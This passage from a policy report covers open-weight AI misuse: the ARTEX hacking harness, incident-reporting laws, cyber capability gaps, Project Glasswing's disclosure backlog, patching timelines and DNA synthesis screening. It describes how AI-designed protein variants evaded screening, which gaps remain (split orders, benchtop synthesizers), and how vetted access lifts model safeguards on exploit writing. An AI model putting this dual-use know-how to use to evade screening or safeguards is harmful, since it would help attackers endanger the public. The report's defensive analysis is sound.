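Delisting comes after these warnings because everyone can see it and it may draw attention to the model. The developer of ARTEX removed it from GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels up to 24 November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. The removal may not have caused this spread, since it coincided with heavy news coverage and some of the panels belong to researchers, but it clearly didn't prevent the spread. The Chinese security company ThreatBook has since withdrawn a similar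 tool, CyberStrikeAI, but The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that independent versions remain available.

Some signs of misuse stay useful longer than others. The FBI's December warning lists 102 internet addresses (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), but cloud companies may later give those addresses to innocent customers. Attackers can also change a program's name in seconds. The published list should focus on the behaviour that makes the tool useful, such as querying many services in quick succession, because attackers will find this harder to hide. If criminals are already using the model, the agency should publish the list immediately rather than wait until day 30.

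If the model has 400 derivatives, testers could test the 20 most downloaded and a random 20 of the other 380. If none of the random 20 is dangerous, up to 14% of the 380, or about 53 models, could still be dangerous at the 95% confidence level. The testers should publish that range and not describe the untested derivatives as safe.

Reviewers check whether attacks on decoys and real companies have fallen, and whether the original finding still holds. Libraries can restore models they removed by mistake. The developer should also find out why its tests didn't detect the danger, because its next model may have the same problem.

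The real response to ARTEX, made without such a plan, took about as long. Misuse began by August, and CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) appeared on 7 October. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) followed on 30 October with detailed advice for defenders, and the FBI issued its first alert on 13 November. A plan could have shortened the five weeks between CrowdStrike's report and the FBI's alert, but it would not have helped before anyone knew about the misuse.

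This order suits hacking tools. If the model instead helped people make biological weapons, the agency would warn a much smaller group, and might never publish details that could also teach an attacker.

### Legal duties to report incidents

The law requires developers of some open-weight models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law exempts a model because its weights are public.

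But SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which excludes many open-weight ones. The training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second:

2.1 million × 3,600 × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵

Even at full speed, that is only about 15% of the threshold. OpenAI has to report incidents involving its largest models, but apparently not those involving gpt-oss.

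Misuse generally counts under SB 53 only if it also contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The theft of 67,000 people's data from South Korean institutions would almost certainly not have counted.

The EU's AI Act covers more models and smaller harms than California's law. Tse and colleagues note that providers of openly licensed models with "systemic risk" must track and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A single death can count as a serious incident. Someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks can become its legal provider and take on the same duty. However, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the duty does not yet apply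 to many of the models already released.

All these duties depend on what the developer learns. A company that receives no usage records may first hear of an attack from the news, if at all. In practice, the laws also don't cover the anonymous publisher of a model with its safeguards removed, or the developer of a harness such as ARTEX, which contains no model. California partly makes up for this by accepting reports from the public, since a victim or an outside researcher will often find the misuse first. Regulators that collect breach reports could also ask which harness and model investigators found, and where the model was running.

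## Preparing computer systems before capabilities spread

New hacking abilities have usually appeared in closed models some months before they appeared in models anyone could download. During those months, software maintainers can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards or monitoring. How much they achieve depends on how long the gap lasts and how quickly fixes are installed on affected computers.

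### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous AI out of circulation indefinitely. Training the most advanced model costs more each year, but reproducing any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A government trying to stop one ability from spreading could start by monitoring a few large data centres, but within a couple of years it might have to monitor laptops. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough.

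Toner's alternative is to make full use of what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't do it yet. The buffer begins with a clear forecast, so it can start before any model has the ability. Suppose researchers can tell in January that models will soon write complete exploits, a closed model does it in April, and an open-weight model does it in August. The adaptation buffer is seven months, three months longer than the preparation time between the two models.

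Better forecasts can let defenders start preparing earlier, and a modest delay in releasing open-weight models can give them more time before capabilities spread. Toner suggests using this time to train the operators of power grids and similar systems, build the best models into defensive products, and plan how to recover from large attacks.

Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough. Operators may find the changes too hard to make in time, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case, it would be too late to delay the spread of these capabilities. The harness ARTEX is a partial example, since attackers were misusing it with existing models within about a month of its release.

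### How far open-weight models trail

AISI published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026. It gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen required only a general technical background, 25 matched the skills of someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including the 32-step network it later used to test Kimi K3.

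For each open-weight model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and measured the time between their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
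| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | Not stated |

AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The last row of the table doesn't fit this estimate well. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek V4-Pro was probably more than seven months behind on long attacks. The gap has narrowed more clearly on short tasks than on whole attacks, and AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

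The open-weight models were also cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much per task as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 2% as much as Opus 4.5. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro attempts for the price of one Claude attempt, although V4-Pro typically didn't get as far.

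AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. The study covers only hacking, so its results can't be applied to biology. AISI also warned that the results should not be read as a prediction of how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured.

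In June, Anthropic expected models with Mythos's hacking ability to become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. In August, four months after Mythos Preview, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that partly matches that ability and, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is further behind the best closed models, at six to seven months. Defenders would still be wise to plan for a gap of about four months, because being ready too early does little harm compared with being late.

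### Who got early access

In April 2026, Anthropic set up a programme to give defenders access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Open-source software matters because companies everywhere build on it, though volunteers maintain much of it.

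In June, about 150 more organisations in 15 countries joined Project Glasswing, according to CyberScoop. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that they included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the successor model was available in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code. It also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

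Anthropic opened applications much more widely in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's ordinary models block most cybersecurity work, and security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks at different levels of access. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks at the lowest level, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and none at the middle level, which also covers authorised attacks on a client's systems. At the middle level, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

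Neowin reports that in April OpenAI was opening a security version of GPT-5.4 to thousands of developers, while Anthropic limited Mythos to a few companies. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out the three levels of access it used from May. Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get a version that refuses fewer requests, and a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses the fewest.

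In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw, to check that a fix works. The standard model refuses. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server, but it won't run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live website. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly to be more permissive, so it isn't much better at hacking than ordinary GPT-5.5.

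### What defenders found and how much they fixed

Large companies had impressive early results. A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, shipped more than five times its usual number of fixes in one release.

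Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that the company's own scans of open-source software had confirmed 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. But nobody has published a matching count of how many flaws have been fixed.

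Fixes are easier to track in open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a ledger of its own scans' findings there. The latest figures, from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), are for 2 November, when the ledger had 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

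Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives 217 as the project's total number of fixes, which is certainly too low. Mozilla alone fixed more than that in one version of Firefox, and the ledger leaves out what partners fixed in their own products. The ledger may also be incomplete for open-source software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that it showed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, has also traced 442 entries in CVE, the standard public list of software flaws, to Anthropic.

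Even with 421 fixes, though, only about 1% of the findings would have led to a fix. The main reason is that maintainers haven't heard about most of them. People have to check each finding before Anthropic reports it, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that its reviewers had got through about 6,000 of more than 29,000 in six months. At that pace, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years:

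23,000 ÷ (6,000 ÷ 6) = 23 months

That is several times the preparation time AISI measured, and the scans keep adding to the backlog. Some of the backlog doesn't matter much, because the model overstates how serious flaws are. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A team that checked the worst-looking findings first would still miss some serious flaws and waste time on less serious ones.

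VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It may be partly right. But a successful programme would also keep this number low, because flaws would be fixed before attackers found them. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them.

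### Why maintainers asked for slower disclosure

In May, several open-source maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people. A maintainer has to reproduce each reported flaw, decide whether it is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average.

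Disclosure deadlines make a sudden batch of reports of software flaws worse. By convention, whoever finds a flaw makes it public after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. Suppose two volunteers can each fix one serious flaw a week, and a company reports 40 to them on the same day. After 90 days, or nearly 13 weeks, they will have fixed about 26. If the company keeps to the deadline, attackers can then read about the 14 that remain unfixed. Sending two reports a week would avoid this without delaying any fixes.

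Delaying public reports of flaws is only safe while nobody else finds the same flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The security company Calif found one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported the same flaws. Maintainers, researchers and hosting companies worked for about two months to prepare fixes and protect websites before the public announcement. If two teams of defenders can find the same flaws, an attacker with a similar model might find them too.

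Anthropic's ledger also suggests this. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,650 by November. VulnCheck thinks that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The rise was so abrupt that a change in how Anthropic labels duplicates could explain some of it.

In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a faster service that skips human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends it only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, because maintainers must check the unreviewed reports themselves. The team behind curl, a data transfer program built into billions of devices, had assessed 25 of its 34 published reports by November. It rejected 19 because they were not security flaws and rated the other six as low severity. Experts have searched curl for flaws for decades, so other projects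 may get more useful reports, but few have as much experience dismissing bad ones.

Fixing flaws is easier for companies that scan their own code, because the people who find the flaws can also fix them. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. AI can also write fixes for volunteers, but someone still has to review them. The Hacker News cites research from two security companies showing that AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws.

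### A timetable for patching

A fix protects a computer only once someone has installed it. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a popular program at month 0, the program's maker ships a fix at month 1, and the share of computers without the fix then halves every two months. An open-weight model that can find and exploit the flaw arrives at month 4 or month 7, the two ends of AISI's range. The shares still exposed are:

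Month 4: ½^((4 − 1) ÷ 2) = ½^1.5 ≈ 35%

Month 7: ½^((7 − 1) ÷ 2) = ½³ = 12.5%

Three more months of preparation cut the exposed share by almost two-thirds. The halving time is an assumption, and real ones vary widely. Organisations take a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, but they prioritise those flaws.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. "Automatic updates" means the exposed share halves about every two weeks. The last two rows assume that 20% of the computers never get the fix because they are too old for their makers to support.

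| Situation | Exposed at month 4 | Exposed at month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 35% | 12.5% |
| Fix ships at month 3 | 71% | 25% |
| Automatic updates | 2% | Less than 0.1% |
| 20% of computers unsupported | 48% | 30% |
| 20% unsupported, but owners isolate three-quarters of those | 33% | 15% |

Automatic updates help far more than three extra months would. They suit phones and browsers better than hospitals and factories, where a faulty update can stop a machine people depend on, so staff test updates first. Owners can shorten that testing for the few computers that can be reached from the internet and take longer over the rest.

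Unsupported devices limit what extra time can achieve. If 20% of computers could not get the fix, 21% would still be exposed a year after it shipped. Owners of unsupported devices have to replace or isolate them, for example by putting an old hospital scanner on a separate network that the internet and office computers can't reach. Isolation costs less than replacement, but it fails if someone later connects the separate network to the office network for convenience.

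Attacks may start earlier than the timetable shows. Once a fix is released, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. ExploitBench gives models this kind of help, and GLM-5.2 already made partial progress on the benchmark. For an easy flaw, attackers might not need to wait for a better open-weight model, so attacks could begin at month 1, when nobody has installed the fix.

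A small exposed share can also leave most organisations open to attack. If each of a company's 20 computers has a 12.5% chance of lacking the fix, independently of the others, the chance that at least one lacks it is 93%:

1 − 0.875²⁰ ≈ 93%

In practice, one administrator often updates all of a company's computers together, so some companies will have no exposed computers and others will have many.

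### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue, an earlier attack tool, gives some idea of how this works in practice. The US National Security Agency had developed it to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online, where anyone could copy it, so it could no longer be recalled.

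On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that locked files for ransom and used EternalBlue to spread between computers. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The American and British governments later linked the attackers to North Korea. The fix had been available for 59 days when the attack began. Under the timetable's assumption, half of all computers would still have been exposed.

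WannaCry disrupted at least a third of the health service's trusts in England and forced hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so a fix was available but nobody had installed it. It also found that better-managed firewalls would have protected hospitals even without the fix. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and released a free public fix for it only after the outbreak had begun.

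NotPetya struck six weeks after WannaCry and did far more damage, about $10 billion according to the White House. It used EternalBlue but also stole passwords from the computers it infected, which let it spread to machines that had the fix. An organisation that had responded to WannaCry only by installing the fix could still lose its whole network.

The exploit stayed useful for years. In August 2018, 17 months after the fix, a variant of WannaCry halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Staff had connected a new machine to the factory network without checking it for viruses, and other machines on the network still lacked the fix. The timetable would leave only about 0.3% of the world's computers exposed by then, but TSMC's exposed machines shared a network that the company had probably assumed nothing harmful could enter.

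EternalBlue attacked one set of flaws, so a single update protected any computer that installed it. But an open-weight model can look for different flaws in every program it is given, so defenders have to keep searching for flaws.

### The argument over restricted access

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because nobody yet knew how to release it safely. In June, it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate work. If Anthropic had offered the model to everyone with weak safeguards, attackers could have used it immediately, leaving no time to prepare. The limited release gave companies such as Mozilla months to fix flaws while few others could find them as easily.

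Critics reply that most defenders were left out. The AI security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that the restrictions kept strong tools from defenders while open models reached attackers. OpenAI similarly told Nextgov/FCW that it preferred "responsible, trusted access" to limiting such abilities to a very small group of partners (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026). By June about 200 organisations had joined Glasswing, a tiny share of those that run important systems. The first product to offer a Mythos model to a wider group of customers came out in August, the same month that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

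In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier doubts that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to judge. If older models with good harnesses could find many of the same flaws, restricting Mythos gained less time than Anthropic believed, but it also deprived defenders of less. The evidence is mixed. Some security companies reproduced parts of Mythos's work with other models, but in AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated networks.

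Wider access would also have added to the backlog. Anthropic already had more findings than people could check, so hundreds of extra teams scanning the same open-source programs would mostly have sent more reports to the same tired volunteers. However, a bank or hospital supplier that scans its own code can fix what it finds. The strongest criticism of the restrictions is therefore that they lasted too long for such organisations, which could have used the months before August to repair their systems.

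Money can relieve some of the shortage on the open-source side, though free use of a model helps a volunteer less than another person to review fixes. OpenAI's security programme, *Daybreak*, now offers defenders $1 billion in credits. Most small organisations have nobody who could use the credits, so they depend on their suppliers. The most useful change for them may be one that Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June, when OpenAI began letting security companies build its vetted models into the products they sell.

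## Guarding the physical steps of biological misuse

Biological misuse calls for different defences from hacking, because we can't patch human bodies as we patch software. But a model's advice isn't enough to make anyone ill. An attacker also needs biological materials, laboratory equipment and the skill to use them. Any of these can be a chokepoint, a step that the attacker can't avoid and that someone else can still control.

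Checks on physical steps matter more as open-weight models improve. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared how well AI models refuse dangerous biological requests and found the strongest safeguards in a few closed models. Those safeguards offer little security if a capable open-weight model answers the same requests, but checks on DNA orders work whichever model the customer used.

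### Models that advise and models that design

Language models could help an attacker by explaining a procedure, adapting it to the equipment the attacker has and suggesting why an experiment failed. Biological design models propose new sequences. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have used one to design a significantly altered virus, though it infects bacteria, not people.

A design is only a string of letters until someone makes and tests the molecule, and many designs fail. Design models are therefore most useful to people who already have training and a laboratory, while novices probably gain more from a language model's advice. AI agents may weaken this distinction. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes agents that plan a task and operate specialist tools for the user. Bengio and colleagues found little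 research on how much such agents help novices.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024, including leading language models. Developers published the weights of about 23% of them and the code for running 58%. Someone could retrain some of the models without published weights at modest cost, because 46% of all the models come with their training data and most are small.

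Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard. Safeguards were documented for 95% of leading language models but for only 1.4% of the rest, or fewer than 20 models. A few developers left sequences from dangerous viruses out of the training data, but Epoch AI warns that people with the weights can restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. Epoch AI's staff checked every reported safeguard by hand, so the count probably includes few false positives, though it may miss safeguards that developers never described.

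Most of these models have ordinary scientific uses, so the total doesn't measure danger. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source:

23% × 61.5% ≈ 14%

About one in seven of the best tools was both high-risk and fully open. The ratings were based on accessibility as well as ability, so open tools were more likely to count as high-risk.

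### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Active Site trial that tested whether a model's advice helps someone at a laboratory bench, which written tests can't show. The results surprised most forecasters. The 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off.

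The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The researchers also recorded success on each task, the time it took and how far participants got before failing.

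| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate assumed when planning the trial, all three tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Completed all three tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference on the main measure was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI making completion from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

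AI did seem to help with parts of the work. People who had it grew cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

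The participants' records help explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices couldn't easily spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text can't convey. Heavier users of AI were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users.

The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that a high score on a written test makes a novice competent. Brent and McKelvey had argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial doesn't refute this, because a motivated user might practise for longer than eight weeks or start with more training. But it shows that someone with plausible instructions still has a lot of difficult work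 to do.

The result also can't settle the question for later models, since even GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's final weeks. Some obstacles were errors, such as the wrong DNA sequences, that a better model might not make. Others, such as poor manual technique, may persist until people can hand the work to automated laboratories. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial could also make the process look easier than it is, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate, simplified tasks.

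### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it, much as an engineer might order a machined part. IFP, an American think tank, considers these orders the most promising place to intervene, because they reveal both what someone wants and who wants it. Screening usually works like this:

1. The customer sends the supplier a sequence and says who will use it.
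2. The supplier checks that the customer is real and has a legitimate reason to buy DNA.
3. Software compares the sequence with a large database. It flags the order if the closest match is a "sequence of concern", such as part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin.
4. A specialist examines each flagged order and may ask the customer about the research and its approvals.
5. The supplier ships the DNA or refuses, reports suspicious orders to the authorities and keeps a record.

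The specialist's review matters because most alarms are false. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which ten are malicious, and the software flags all ten along with 0.5% of the harmless ones. Specialists then have to review about 5,000 harmless orders to find the ten malicious ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* notes that software often flags harmless sequences just because they come from a regulated organism. It also treats customer checks as a separate safeguard that can't replace sequence checks, since a trusted laboratory can make a mistake or employ a malicious person.

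The database is hard to build because governments list dangerous organisms and toxins, but not which of an organism's many genes are dangerous. An industry consortium has therefore been compiling a shared list of sequences that every system should catch.

### A weakness that Microsoft found and helped repair

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that open-source protein design models could help someone get a toxin past this screening. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and different chains can fold into nearly the same shape. A model might therefore change a toxin's sequence but keep its shape, and software that looks for familiar sequences might not recognise it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

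Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used such models to generate thousands of variants of a known toxin on a computer, without making any of them. They then worked with two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test whether screening software would have detected the variants. Most might have got through, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

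The researchers treated the discovery like a serious software flaw, using procedures borrowed from computer emergency response teams. They first told people who could help fix it. A group that included several makers of screening software worked on it confidentially for ten months. They sent the patch to DNA suppliers around the world, and the study appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that *Science* rejected the paper's first version because the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work. Horvitz then arranged for a non-profit to hold the sensitive details and decide how much each person could see. The journal had never used such a system before.

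Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the repaired tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed more likely to work as toxins. The exact improvement is hard to state because the tools differed at the start, and because the earlier finding that most variants might escape also covered less promising variants. Even so, the study shows that defenders can repair a weakness exposed by released models without recalling the models. People still have the design models, but suppliers that have installed the updated software will screen their DNA orders with it.

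The researchers used computer predictions to judge which variants might work, and a protein with the right predicted shape can still be harmless, so the remaining 3% does not measure how often an attack would succeed. A later laboratory study with safe proteins found that the design models tested may not be good enough to change a sequence beyond recognition while keeping the protein working. This could change as the models improve.

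*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (July 2026), tested whether four patched tools could also recognise such variants when they were split into pieces. Two did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But every tool became less reliable as the pieces looked less like natural sequences. The long-term remedy is software that predicts what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, but no version is ready for everyday use. A short piece may also contain too little information for a prediction, in which case suppliers would need to consider the customer and related orders as well.

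Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. That gave them the access they needed to make the repair, but it is also a reason to want independent tests.

### What screening misses

The simplest gap is a supplier that doesn't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on biological safety. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

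Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. A person who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being caught:

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

A person who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid being caught. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and public statements to leave attackers unsure which companies might accept a dangerous order.

Reports to the police also make repeated attempts riskier. If a person tries three suppliers at random, the chance that at least one catches them is about 98%:

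1 − 0.28³ ≈ 98%

This protects people only if the supplier reports the order and somebody investigates. If suppliers merely refuse, a customer can keep trying until one accepts.

Split orders are harder to notice because each supplier may see only a harmless-looking part of what a customer wants. Methods for joining short pieces of DNA have also improved. Monrad and colleagues no longer consider screening gene-length sequences sufficient by itself, and they add that AI agents may defeat many current procedures unless developers patch them. Suppliers could compare orders with one another, but customers often treat their sequences as trade secrets, so any such system has to keep the sequences confidential.

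Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the user's own laboratory, so users don't have to order it from a supplier. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes the danger that someone could turn an AI-generated design into a protein with "no gatekeeper required". Manufacturers can check who buys the machines and build screening into them, but older machines may have no such controls. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works on this problem full-time.

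Some routes don't involve synthetic DNA, because biologists can alter existing DNA or obtain living samples. Sentinel Bio has therefore started work on other chokepoints, including companies that do laboratory work for hire, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

### Rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

American screening policy began with voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The Biden administration later made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a 2025 order from President Trump called for a replacement and left the rules uncertain. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

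NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

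The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will set the standards and test suppliers by trying to get past their screening. This is a big improvement on letting companies vouch for themselves. But the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it guarantees no money for NIST's work.

It also doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may find it easier to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers doesn't have to screen. Another problem, according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, is that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older benchtop machines but doesn't require it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a separate July policy on high-risk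 research that makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing such work.

NTI urges Congress to combine two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that would extend screening to every supplier in the US market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter for compulsory screening whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support such a law, because their competitors would have to bear the same costs.

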